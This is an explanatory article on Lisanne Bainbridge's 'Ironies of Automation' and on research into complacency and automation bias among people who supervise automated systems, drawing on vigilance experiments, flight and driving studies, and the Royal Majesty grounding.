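# Ironies of automation and complacency toward reliable systems

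## What are the ironies of automation?

The ironies of automation are problems that arise when a machine takes over most of a job and a person stays on to monitor it. The person has less to do, but must still notice when the machine goes wrong, find out why, and take over. These duties are difficult, and someone who no longer does the everyday work is badly prepared for them. The name comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied how people run industrial plants. She used "irony" to mean a set of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of the expected result. For example, engineers automate a plant to eliminate human error, but this leads to human errors that are harder to deal with.

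Paper-making shows how the job changes. At Frogmore Mill, the historian Stefan Krebs watched two paper-makers run a small machine dating from 1902. They kept walking up and down beside it, reaching between the hot drying cylinders to touch the moving sheet and adjusting handles and knobs. They told him they had also worked by ear, listening to the boiler and the vacuum box, and had judged the paper's moisture by touch. People who work like this control the process by hand, and they know how it is going because finding out is most of their work.

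Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School studied three paper mills, among other workplaces, for her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), when computers were replacing hands-on control. Operators who had judged pulp by its feel and smell now had to read patterns in a control system's data, as Burton-Jones explains in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* The work became cleaner and safer. Some operators distrusted the computer. Others relied on it so completely that they could not recognise a problem on the mill floor unless it showed on their screens, Merle Rubin noted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*. Zuboff also met workers who understood their company better than before. At the most advanced mill, according to the commentary *I wouldn’t bank on IT*, operators lost so much concentration that they had to write out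 logs of their work, although they knew the computer made the logs unnecessary.

Those mill workers had become operators (also called supervisors), people who watch an automated system and must step in when it goes wrong.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argued that designers who see operators as unreliable and inefficient will want to remove them from the plant, but that designers' own mistakes also cause operating problems. She had no figures for this, and people who had collected some were reluctant to publish them because the numbers were hard to interpret. Designers can also automate only the tasks they know how to specify. Operators are left with the rest, which might include starting up the plant or dealing with unforeseen faults. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and Bainbridge complained that designers might give little thought to supporting the people who had to do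 them.

In the plants Bainbridge had in mind, the operator's remaining duties were to check that the automatic control was working and, if it was not, to call someone more experienced or take over.

An operator who takes over from an automated system needs manual skill. When an experienced operator raises a tank from one steady temperature to another, for example, the change takes very few control movements and the temperature climbs smoothly and settles, while a beginner overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. Bainbridge took this contrast from studies of process operators and added that physical skills decay without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. A veteran who has spent years watching a computer may therefore be a beginner again. A practised operator acts on a confident expectation of how the plant will respond, but a rusty one has to make a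 move, wait for the response and correct it. If the response looks odd, the rusty operator cannot easily tell whether the plant has a fault or the last move was a poor one. The extra corrections add to the workload when something is already wrong with the plant. Bainbridge wrote that one can argue that a person in that position needs more skill than average and a lighter load.

Operators also need knowledge to diagnose a fault, and knowledge, too, is harder to retrieve when it is rarely used. Bainbridge asked readers to think of a school subject they had passed an exam in and ignored ever since. Knowledge of how a plant behaves also grows mainly through trying things and seeing what happens, so people retain little from classroom teaching without practice. The first people to supervise an automated plant were its former manual operators, and the plant relied on skills they had built up by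 hand. Bainbridge worried that their successors would never have had the chance to acquire those skills. The term "deskilling" covers both losing a skill through disuse and failing to gain it because a machine does the work.

Bainbridge used the term working storage for the running picture of a process that operators keep in mind while controlling it. The picture consists mostly of conclusions they have already drawn, such as what the plant is about to do, what will need attention in ten minutes and which option is no longer open, with few raw readings. Later researchers use the term situation awareness for knowing what a system is doing now, what that means and what it will do next. The picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge pointed out that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn to get the feel of the process. An operator called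 to an automated plant by an alarm doesn't have that time. The operator is out of the loop, meaning that he or she has stopped taking part in the task and has lost situation awareness, so any quick action will be based on very little information.

In principle, the operator could be given a smaller job, only watching the plant and calling for help. Bainbridge thought this would fail too, because a supervisor without recent practice would be no better placed to take over, and because people are bad at watching for rare events. She cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, and concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention to a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. She remarked that making the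 operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The order at Zuboff's mill was an example of this remedy.

Bainbridge argued that the operator who monitors a computer has "an impossible task", for a reason she considered more serious than inattention. The company installed the computer because it controls the plant better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to check it. If the rules for a decision are fully specified, the computer applies them faster than a person can, to more variables and with more exact criteria, so nobody can follow along in real time. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

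Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She linked this to the value people place on being able to take over from the automation, and to a job that had become very boring but still carried great responsibility.

Bainbridge suggested that perhaps the final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators of less reliable systems get practice from their ordinary work. Imagine one plant that needs hand control twice a week and another that needs it once in five years. Crews at the first plant get about a hundred practice opportunities a year between them. At the second, most operators will not be on shift when the event comes, and whoever is on shift may be handling it for the first time. Training has to provide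 the practice that the job no longer does. The second plant is not necessarily more dangerous, since it also has far fewer emergencies.

### The basic terms

Bainbridge wrote that the operator's contribution may become more crucial as a control system becomes more *advanced*, and that training may matter most where intervention is *rarely* needed. These claims concern two different properties of a machine, capability and reliability. Capability is how hard and varied the tasks a system can do are. Reliability is the share of cases in which the automation does its task correctly. A parking sensor that beeps correctly on 99 of 100 approaches to a wall is 99 per cent reliable. A car that parks itself is more capable than a car with a sensor, but it may well be less reliable. An automation failure is a case in which the machine acts wrongly or misses something it should have caught, such as the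 one approach in 100 that the sensor gets wrong.

Degree of automation describes how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information through analysis and choice to action. In a car, a navigation device can show the traffic, estimate the time each route would take, or choose a route, and a self-driving car will also drive it. A single scale doesn't quite fit cockpits, because an aircraft can have a lot of automated control and little automated monitoring, or the reverse. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), a NASA study that Bainbridge drew on, separated the two. An autopilot controls the aircraft while the pilot monitors it, whereas a warning system monitors the pilot's flying.

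Complacency means checking automation less often than some standard requires, so that people notice its failures late or not at all. Suppose a smoke alarm's manufacturer asks for a test every month. After ten years without trouble, a householder stops testing it, and the battery goes flat without anyone knowing. Without a standard, it is hard to tell whether someone who rarely checks is careless or busy with something more useful.

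Automation bias is following a machine's recommendation, or taking its silence to mean that nothing is wrong, instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. A driver might follow the navigation system down a road marked as closed, or a writer might leave "form" where "from" belongs because the spelling checker did not underline it. The term appears in the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, including by being aware of this bias (*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, 2026).

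The research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats complacency and automation bias as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. It is still useful to distinguish the householder's complacency in not looking at the alarm at all from the driver's automation bias in looking at the navigation screen and ignoring the road sign.

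### Three claims that travel together

Bainbridge's paper is among the most widely read in the study of people and machines. Barry Strauch, in a tribute also called *Ironies of Automation*, counted 1,800 scholarly works citing it by early November 2016, compared with 564 for Wiener and Curry. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, looked at three fields that depend on complex technology and concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. They relied on published or reported cases, so they could not tell how widespread the problems were. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, applied the idea to their own discipline, arguing that training, procedures and design can each worsen the problem they are meant to solve. Since then, Bainbridge's paper has become a standard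 starting point for research on people who supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little direction in between. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), on how users oversee such agents, traces its subject back to her.

Bainbridge's paper makes three separate claims: people who supervise automation check it poorly, they lose skill, and they take over badly when it fails. Later retellings have compressed these claims. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), for example, describes the irony as a single relationship: the more a system can do, the more the operator's skills and awareness degrade. Bainbridge did not propose this relationship and had no data from which to derive it.

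Poor checking, lost skill and a missing picture of the system can each occur without the others. A pilot can watch the instruments carefully and still have forgotten how to land in a crosswind. A passenger who has a valid licence and plenty of recent driving practice may watch the road for an hour and still not know which turn comes next, because people build that picture by making the decisions rather than by watching. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* draws on work by Endsley and Kiris from 1995 to separate immediate situation awareness from practised skill in a similar way. The time scales also differ. According to Bainbridge, attention to a quiet display fails within about half an hour and the picture of the plant takes fifteen to thirty minutes to build, whereas skill presumably fades over months or years. Poor checking raises the miss probability, which is the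 chance that the operator misses a failure that has occurred. Lost skill and a missing picture also do damage after the operator has caught the failure.

Bainbridge's evidence in 1983 was uneven. On skill, she cited studies showing that experienced operators control a process better than beginners, but none that followed the same operators as their skill decayed. About later generations of operators, she reported only "some concern". Wiener and Curry had a little more evidence, but it was testimony. Airline trainers told them of perceptible skill losses in pilots who used automatic equipment extensively. One training manager wrote that good first officers, after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011 airliner, showed "inactivity or complacency" when they moved back to the older Boeing 707, and that the airline had doubled part of their training. The letter describes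 a change of attitude at least as much as a loss of skill. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident that investigators had attributed even partly to lost flying proficiency, and they listed the speed at which manual skills deteriorate as an unanswered question.

Bainbridge's account of how operators in direct control think was well supported and came from her own earlier research. She inferred from it what would happen when operators had to take over an automated plant in an emergency. The inference was good, but the experiments she cited on sharing work between people and computers had mixed results. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator.

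Bainbridge cited no specific accidents. Strauch later found several that fit her description, including one on a cruise ship carrying 4,454 people. The captain and staff captain had entered the wrong sea state into the navigation system. When the ship began to wander, they widened its steering limits, partly to silence alarms, and left the bridge. The second mate, who did not know about the settings, saw the turns growing, switched to manual steering and caused larger and larger swings. The ship heeled 24 degrees and 298 people were injured. The swings match what Bainbridge had predicted of an operator who takes over unprepared. But Strauch chose the case because it fits, and it mainly illustrates the problem of taking over without knowing what the system is doing. Nothing in his account shows that the mate's steering skills had declined from lack of practice.

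The claim about checking looks like the best supported of the three, because decades of vigilance research stood behind it. That research established a vigilance decrement, meaning that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch. Bainbridge went further than this finding by calling monitoring beyond half an hour "impossible". Wiener and Curry had also cautioned that the experiments dealt mainly with perception, such as spotting a light, whereas a pilot who monitors fuel has to work out from speed, distance and consumption whether the aircraft will reach its destination. Wickens and Kessel, whose work Strauch places before Bainbridge's paper, provided more direct evidence by showing that people detect failures better when they control a system by hand than when they monitor an automatic one.

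None of this work varied how reliable the automation was. Bainbridge asserted, without a citation, that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Three years earlier, Wiener and Curry had treated this as an open question, and their guess was different. They thought people would handle very unreliable equipment well because they would expect trouble, and that very reliable equipment would leave little need for anyone to detect failures. They worried most about equipment of middling reliability, which might seem highly reliable until it failed, and whose operator might then be unable to cope.

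## Do people check automation less as it becomes more reliable?

People usually check automation less as it becomes more reliable, at least in experiments that give them other work at the same time, but the evidence is weaker than is commonly thought. In the most-cited experiment, the share of failures people caught did not differ significantly between a more reliable machine and a less reliable one. Later experiments did find that people miss more failures when the machine is more reliable, but the machines they used still failed far more often than the most dependable real ones do.

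Most of these researchers also inferred how much people were checking from how many failures they missed. This inference can be wrong because a person may look straight at a gauge and not notice that its reading is abnormal. Studies that track eye movements measure checking more directly, but there are fewer of them.

### Watching for rare signals

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth, whose vigilance experiments Bainbridge cited, to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, and despite extensive training they missed more of the blips on their screens as a watch went on. Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, which Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) describe in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. A thin pointer moved round a white background in regular steps and occasionally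 jumped twice as far as usual. Volunteers watched for two hours and reported the double jumps.

Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book about tank crews. Later experimenters confirmed the pattern many times and found that at least half of the loss comes in the first 15 minutes. The vigilance decrement is therefore well established, but a 10 per cent loss is much smaller than Bainbridge's word "impossible" suggests.

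Psychologists still disagree about what declines. A watcher can miss a signal because it looked no different from the background, or because it looked slightly different and the watcher wasn't sure enough to report it. Researchers use signal detection theory to separate the two. They take the share of signals a person reports (hits) and the share of non-signals reported by mistake (false alarms), convert each into standard deviations on a normal curve, and subtract the second from the first. The result, written d′, measures sensitivity. If a watcher's hits fall from 80 to 70 per cent during a watch while false alarms fall from 5 to 2.5 per cent, d′ stays at about 2.5, which means the watcher can tell signals from background as well as before but has become more reluctant to report them.

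Many researchers have found this growing reluctance, which may develop because people learn how rare the signals are and adjust. Others have found real losses of sensitivity, mostly when signals were hard to make out or events came quickly. A third possibility, the closest to complacency, is that the watcher stops attending to the display for a while. Two researchers had raised it by 1963, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) draws attention to it. A daydreaming watcher reports no signals and raises no false alarms, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a loss of sensitivity combined with more reluctance.

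Mackworth's volunteers looked for the double jumps without help from a machine, and they had no other task. The operator of an automated plant often has other things to do while watching a machine that handles most problems itself, and may have worked with that machine for years. The vigilance decrement also develops within a single watch, and Mackworth found that a half-hour break could remove it. Bainbridge claimed that people stop monitoring a system once it has worked acceptably for a long time. That change is slower, and a rest would presumably not reverse it.

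Real control rooms also have many displays, and vigilance experiments with multiple displays have produced inconsistent results. When Harry Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, their performance began to fall almost immediately. Jack Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although the volunteers missed signals throughout.

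Vigilance experiments have found that people detect a larger share of signals when signals are frequent. Volunteers who trained with frequent signals also did better later than those who trained with rare ones, whether the later signals were frequent or rare. In an experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun that Klein and Feltmate describe, a row of six disks appeared every two seconds, and sometimes one disk was a little larger than the others. The experimenters varied how often this happened, from 2 to 36 per cent of rows. Both hits and false alarms went up as the larger disks became more common. A machine's failures are the signals its operator watches for, and a more reliable machine produces fewer of them. If people respond to failures as they do to larger disks, they should miss a greater share of the failures of a more reliable machine. That prediction was reasonable, but it still had to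 be tested with a machine.

### The 1993 experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, each person did three tasks at once: using a joystick to keep a moving cursor on target, switching pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks at the right level, and monitoring a set of engine gauges. An automatic routine detected and corrected engine malfunctions, but it sometimes missed one, and the participant was then supposed to notice the stray pointer and press a key.

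There were 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes. The automation caught 14 of them (87.5 per cent) at the high-reliability setting and nine (about 56 per cent) at the low-reliability setting. It stayed at one setting throughout for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for the others.

Participants whose automation had constant reliability caught 33 per cent of its failures, while those whose automation alternated in reliability caught 82 per cent. This gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the failures whether or not the reliability varied.

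The share of failures people caught did not differ significantly between the constant high and constant low settings, though later writers often cite these results as proof that people check reliable machines less. People on the low setting saw seven failures every ten minutes and people on the high setting saw two, so if seeing failures were enough to keep people alert, the low group should have done much better. The level of reliability also cannot explain why users of the alternating automation caught more than twice the share of failures that the constant groups caught on average, because its average reliability was about 72 per cent, between the two constant settings. Detection seems to have depended instead on whether the machine's behaviour kept changing and whether people had other things to do.

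The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of reliability level either. Each group was small, because 40 people were spread over two experiments and several conditions, so a moderate difference between high and low reliability could easily have failed to reach significance. The low setting was also too unreliable for any airline to buy, since it missed seven of 16 engine faults.

The second experiment fits poorly with Bainbridge's account, in which an operator with too little to do stops paying attention. In 1993, the people with too little to do performed almost perfectly, while those who missed most of the failures were busy with other tasks and used automation whose reliability stayed constant. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, also places complacency in situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It reports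 that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. The near-perfect scores show that people can watch a few gauges when something keeps happening, but half an hour with several failures is very different from a quiet night in a control room.

An earlier experiment fits this reading. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) gave people a two-hour air traffic control task in which they had to spot aircraft on conflicting courses. Some had an automatic aid that pointed out the conflicts. When the aid failed, once early in the session and once late, the people using it caught the conflicts about as well as those without it. The experiment found no evidence of complacency, but the participants had little to do apart from looking for conflicts, so nothing drew them away from the display. They also met the first failure before they had had much time to come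 to trust the aid.

### Experiments that vary the level

To test whether reliability itself matters, May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) compared several levels of it while holding everything else steady. According to the summary in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019), people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even at low reliability they detected fewer than people who monitored by hand without automation.

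Bagheri and Jamieson reused the 1993 design in 2004 and recorded eye movements. Merritt and colleagues list this study among those in which highly reliable automation made complacency more likely, and report that the effect was stronger when nobody had explained the machine's behaviour to participants. Bagheri and Jamieson also used the eye movements to connect missed failures with less looking. In 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman also found that operators who missed the automation's errors had spent less time looking at the part of the screen that showed what it was doing.

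Where people look only partly explains complacency. In 1997, two groups of researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, where people's eyes would be close to it anyway, but people still became complacent. Merritt and colleagues conclude that people's attention moves to the manual tasks, and that their eyes may or may not follow. An eye tracker can therefore overestimate how much somebody is checking.

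*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) is the most direct test at high reliability. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. As reliability went up, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well. Bailey and Scerbo wrote that realistic levels of reliability "severely impaired an operator's ability to monitor effectively". Monitoring also got worse as people gained experience with the system, and it was worst on the displays that took the most thought to read.

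Bailey's doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004), which Scerbo supervised, appears to report the same pair of studies, so it doesn't count as a replication. It adds that participants who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, were worse monitors overall. This correlation across participants does not establish that trust caused the poor monitoring, since a person who is bad at noticing failures will also see fewer reasons for distrust.

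Both studies by Bailey and Scerbo support the view that the level of reliability affects how much people check. They also suggest why the 1993 experiment might have missed this effect. A machine that misses one fault in eight is unreliable by ordinary standards, and people may treat it much like one that misses nearly half. Their behaviour could change more at levels of reliability higher than those the experiment tested.

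In all experiments of this kind, if the number of malfunctions is fixed, a more reliable machine also fails less often per hour, so the experimenter cannot tell whether people respond to its reliability or to how often it fails. In everyday use, however, a more reliable machine can fail more often per hour. An email filter that sorts 1,000 messages an hour with 99 per cent reliability makes ten mistakes an hour, while a machine that handles ten cases an hour with 90 per cent reliability makes one. Vigilance research would suggest that the filter's user should be more alert, because they see more failures. Someone who thinks that people respond to a machine's track record would expect the filter's user to be less alert.

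In a 1996 experiment by Molloy and Parasuraman, the automation failed only once. Participants did the same kind of multi-task flight simulation for half an hour, and the failure came in either the first or the last ten minutes. Many people missed it, and more missed it when it came late. So people supervising automation also show something like a vigilance decrement, at least when they are busy. Bailey and Scerbo used a version of this design, with a single failure somewhere in three sessions. These experiments are closer to real supervision than the ones with a failure every few minutes, because most real failures are the first that the operator has seen.

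*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, a study from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, found that mind wandering was independent of the automation's reliability. The researchers had expected people supervising more reliable automation to become complacent and let their minds wander more. The study had only 16 participants, all volunteers from the laboratory, so an effect would have had to be large to show up. Mind wandering is also different from failing to check the automation, because a busy participant may ignore the automated gauges while concentrating hard on the fuel.

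### The Royal Majesty

In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with about 1,500 people on board. Less than an hour after departure, the antenna cable for its satellite navigation receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. A few small letters on its display indicated the switch. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions, and the ship drifted further from its planned route for about 34 hours, until it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, some 17 miles off course, with no injuries.

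The officers still checked the ship's position, plotting it on a chart every hour as their routine required. But they took the position from the receiver that had failed and did not properly compare it with a second, independent radio navigation system on the bridge. When the ship approached the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, the chief officer saw something on the radar roughly where a buoy should have been and assumed it was the buoy. Later the second officer failed to find the next buoy but told the captain he had seen it. The US National Transportation Safety Board listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on several warning signs.

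The officers checked often enough, but their checks were no longer independent of the system they were meant to check. This is closer to automation bias than to complacency. The buoy is a clearer example of that bias, because the chief officer had separate evidence and interpreted it in the way that agreed with the machine.

The accident is only suggestive evidence that people check reliable automation less. The officers relied heavily on a receiver that they believed to be dependable, but nobody knows how carefully they would have compared the two systems if the receiver had failed every week. Investigators also write reports about ships that run aground, not voyages on which somebody noticed a loose cable in time. The grounding therefore shows that trained officers can miss a failure for a day and a half with the evidence in front of them, but not how often this happens.

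### Drivers

In 1999, de Waard and colleagues had 20 people travel on a simulated automated highway, in a line of cars with automatic steering and speed control. Near the end, another car pulled in close ahead and the automation did not respond. About half of the drivers did not take back control. The drivers had used the system for only one session, but many already trusted it to handle the road.

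No such highway was ever opened to ordinary drivers, but many cars now have partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver must keep supervising. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared partially automated driving with ordinary driving. About half the studies took place on real roads and half in simulators.

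Drivers looked away more when the automation was on, by an average of about half a standard deviation (0.51, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.73), which psychologists usually call a medium effect. Part of the increase was in looking at the instrument panel, and some of that may have been useful, since the panel can show whether the system is working. But drivers also looked less at the road and mirrors, and more at other things around them. The effect did not differ significantly between real roads and simulators, and a statistical test showed no sign that journals had published only the positive results.

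The results for side tasks, such as texting or adjusting the radio, are weaker. Overall, drivers did slightly more of them with the automation on (0.28 standard deviations). The increase came mainly from three groups in simulators, where it was large (0.76). In the seven groups on real roads, it was 0.11 and not statistically significant. Using a phone in a simulator isn't dangerous, so the road figure is probably the better guide to ordinary behaviour. The side-task results also showed signs of publication bias, which would tend to inflate the published effect.

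Vasta and Biondi found no overall difference in mental workload between driving a car and supervising one, so supervising may not leave more attention free for other things. They think drivers may look around because supervising is boring. Not everything drivers looked at was a distraction. In one simulator study in their collection, by He and colleagues, drivers with automation spent more time looking at cues that helped them anticipate what other traffic would do.

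The 41 studies compare some automation with none, so they cannot show whether drivers would watch a better system less than a worse one. The closest evidence comes from comparing newcomers with experienced users, since drivers learn that a system is reliable by using it without trouble. Naujoks and colleagues found that automation had no overall effect on side tasks among 32 drivers, but the drivers who already knew such systems did more side tasks when the automation was on. Solís-Marcos and colleagues found that experienced users spent more time looking at an additional task. Reagan and colleagues followed ten drivers for four weeks and found that they handled their phones more with the automation on, but only in the later part of the period.

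These are small studies, and people who choose to buy a car with automation may differ from people who don't. But their results are consistent with Bailey and Scerbo's finding that monitoring gets worse with experience. They also suggest a slower change, over weeks of use, than the one Mackworth measured within half an hour. Glances alone cannot show whether the experienced drivers were being careless or had learned when it was safe to look away.

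### How far the laboratory is from the real thing

Busy people tend to catch a smaller share of automation failures as reliability rises, though they catch far more when reliability keeps changing. Researchers are less sure how checking declines. Between the reliability levels tested, it might fall steadily, or it might hold up until people decide that a machine is trustworthy and then drop. Experimenters have compared only a few levels at a time, on different tasks, so their results cannot be combined into one curve.

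Detection can fall much further on a task where people start by catching nearly everything than on one where they already miss most failures. In the 1993 experiment, people with constant automation missed 67 per cent of failures. If a seemingly perfect machine made them miss every one, the miss rate would rise only by half, to 100 per cent. An experiment with a hard task and small groups may therefore find little effect of reliability.

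The larger uncertainty is about scale. The high-reliability setting in the 1993 experiment left participants two failures to catch every ten minutes, or 12 an hour. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* mentions operators whose systems fail once in every 10 million hours of use. The laboratory failure rate was 120 million times as high, and even one failure in a half-hour session would be 20 million times the rate those operators see.

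Someone who supervised such a system for 80,000 hours, or 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, would have less than a one per cent chance of ever seeing it fail. To that operator, a system that fails once in 10 million hours looks the same as one that fails once in 100 million, because neither has ever gone wrong. If people learn how much to check from the failures they see, any further improvement at this level should make no difference to their checking. It could still matter if they also learn from training, colleagues or accident reports. Plenty of real automation, including the driver assistance in many cars, is much less reliable than this, and laboratory experiments are a better guide to how people check it.

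Natural failures at such rates are too rare to wait for, so experimenters have to stage them. But a participant who has seen the machine fail is no longer like an operator who never has, so each person provides only one useful observation. If ten out of 20 drivers miss a staged failure, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. Detecting a moderate difference in the share of failures missed at two high levels of reliability would take hundreds of participants. Each would also need to use the system long enough to stop expecting trouble, which took weeks in the studies of drivers.

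## Is checking less a lapse or a sensible use of attention?

Checking a reliable machine less is often sensible, because each check takes time from something else. It becomes a lapse when people check less than the risk justifies. Most of the experiments described so far do not show which of the two occurred, because the experimenters counted missed failures without working out how much checking the task warranted.

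Researchers disagree about how to interpret the missed failures. Some attribute them to a habit of inattention that grows each time the automation works. Others reply that an operator who divides attention as well as possible can still miss a failure. A third group thinks "complacency" is a label that explains nothing.

### A habit that success strengthens

Parasuraman and Manzey set out the attentional account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. In their model, how closely someone watches a machine depends on the person, the machine and the situation, including how much other work there is. A busy operator with a dependable machine shifts attention to other tasks, sometimes without deciding to. The operator then knows less about what the machine is doing, but the machine usually works, so usually nothing bad happens. This makes the operator a little more inclined to look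 away next time. A failure that the operator notices lowers trust and draws attention back to the machine.

This feedback is lopsided when the machine is reliable. Suppose a machine fails once in 100 cases, and its operator checks half the cases at random and spots 80 per cent of the failures among those she checks. She has a 40 per cent chance of noticing the failure. Unless the failure causes visible trouble later, she will more often than not conclude that the machine got all 100 cases right.

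The loop could explain why experts also become complacent and why simple practice does not cure complacency. Experts have usually seen a longer run of successes than novices, and practice with a machine that works adds more. Bailey and Scerbo's finding that monitoring got worse with experience is consistent with this explanation, but it does not show that the successes caused the inattention.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) makes the idea more precise by simulating the operator as a network of simple connected units. The model reproduced the basic complacency effect and the benefits of varying the automation's reliability and of occasionally returning control to the operator. Explaining these results therefore doesn't require assuming that operators are lazy or smug. But the model reproduced findings that had already been published, which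 is an easier test than predicting new ones.

One result from 1993 is hard to explain as a sensible use of attention. Participants whose automation was always unreliable had the most to gain from checking it, yet they did not do significantly better than those whose automation was always fairly reliable. The result fits better with a habit of checking less that forms when reliability stays constant. Such a habit also fits the much higher score of participants whose automation alternated in reliability.

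### How often should an operator look?

The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that calling operators complacent blames them for missing signals. They wrote that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). In their view, it is fair to call an operator complacent only after showing that the operator checked less often than an optimal operator would have.

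A missed failure does not show that the operator checked too little. Suppose a pilot has several instruments to watch, and the best schedule includes a look at the engine panel every 30 seconds. If each fault shows for only ten seconds, a pilot who follows the schedule perfectly will miss two faults in three. Looking at the panel more often would catch more faults, but the pilot would neglect something more important. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an aviation safety reference, adds that a person can look at the right moment and still not report a signal.

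The optimal rate of checking is hard to calculate. To follow a needle that moves all the time, an observer must read it at least twice as often as it swings at its fastest, so a needle that swings up to three times a minute needs at least six readings a minute. This rule does not help with a gauge that stays still until something breaks. How often to check that gauge depends on how often faults occur, how long they remain visible, and what the operator gives up by looking.

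*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to calculate the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation like the one used in 1993. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability, so in that task greater reliability did not justify checking less. When the modellers applied it to data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than others did, which supports the claim that they were complacent. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency that grows as the automation keeps working should have made them less efficient. Bailey and Scerbo found the opposite trend, though they judged monitoring by how well people detected failures rather than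 by how efficiently they divided their attention.

Moray and Inagaki's standard is now part of the usual definition. Merritt and colleagues, for example, define complacency as "sub-optimal monitoring of automation performance". Anyone who uses this definition has to say what optimal monitoring would have been, and experimenters have rarely done so.

### Is complacency only a label?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that complacency is a folk model, an everyday notion that looks like a scientific explanation. They objected that such models replace one broad label with another instead of breaking it down into things researchers can measure, that no evidence can prove the models wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. Dekker and David Woods had made similar criticisms of the field in 2002.

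The definitions of complacency that SKYbrary lists from the literature illustrate the first complaint. They include overconfidence, self-satisfaction, a low index of suspicion and loss of situation awareness, none of which is easier to observe than complacency itself. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) notes that vigilance can be interpreted as a lack of complacency. On that reading, to say that a pilot missed a warning through complacency is to say only that the pilot was not vigilant. It is much more informative to know that the Royal Majesty's officers took their hourly positions from the receiver that had failed.

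Accident statistics suggest that investigators use the word "complacency" loosely. Aerossurance reports that the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classed 75 per cent of accidents and near misses involving track workers back to 2005 under "complacency and over familiarity". At sea, research cited in *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) attributed about 6 per cent of incidents caused by human or organisational error to complacency. A gap this large is probably due partly to how investigators classified the incidents, though track workers may also be more complacent than sailors. The same review quotes the researchers Arstad and Aven, who think that complacency can be diagnosed only in hindsight.

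In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended three concepts that the critics had attacked: situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance, so they do more than redescribe a good or bad result, and that evidence can count against claims about them.

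This is a good defence of those three concepts, but Dekker and Hollnagel's main example was complacency, which needs its own defence. The experiments provide part of one by showing that evidence can count against claims about complacency. Thackray and Touchstone looked for complacency among people with little else to do and did not find it, so a theory that predicts it in everyone who uses reliable automation would be false. Researchers now make the narrower claim that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention.

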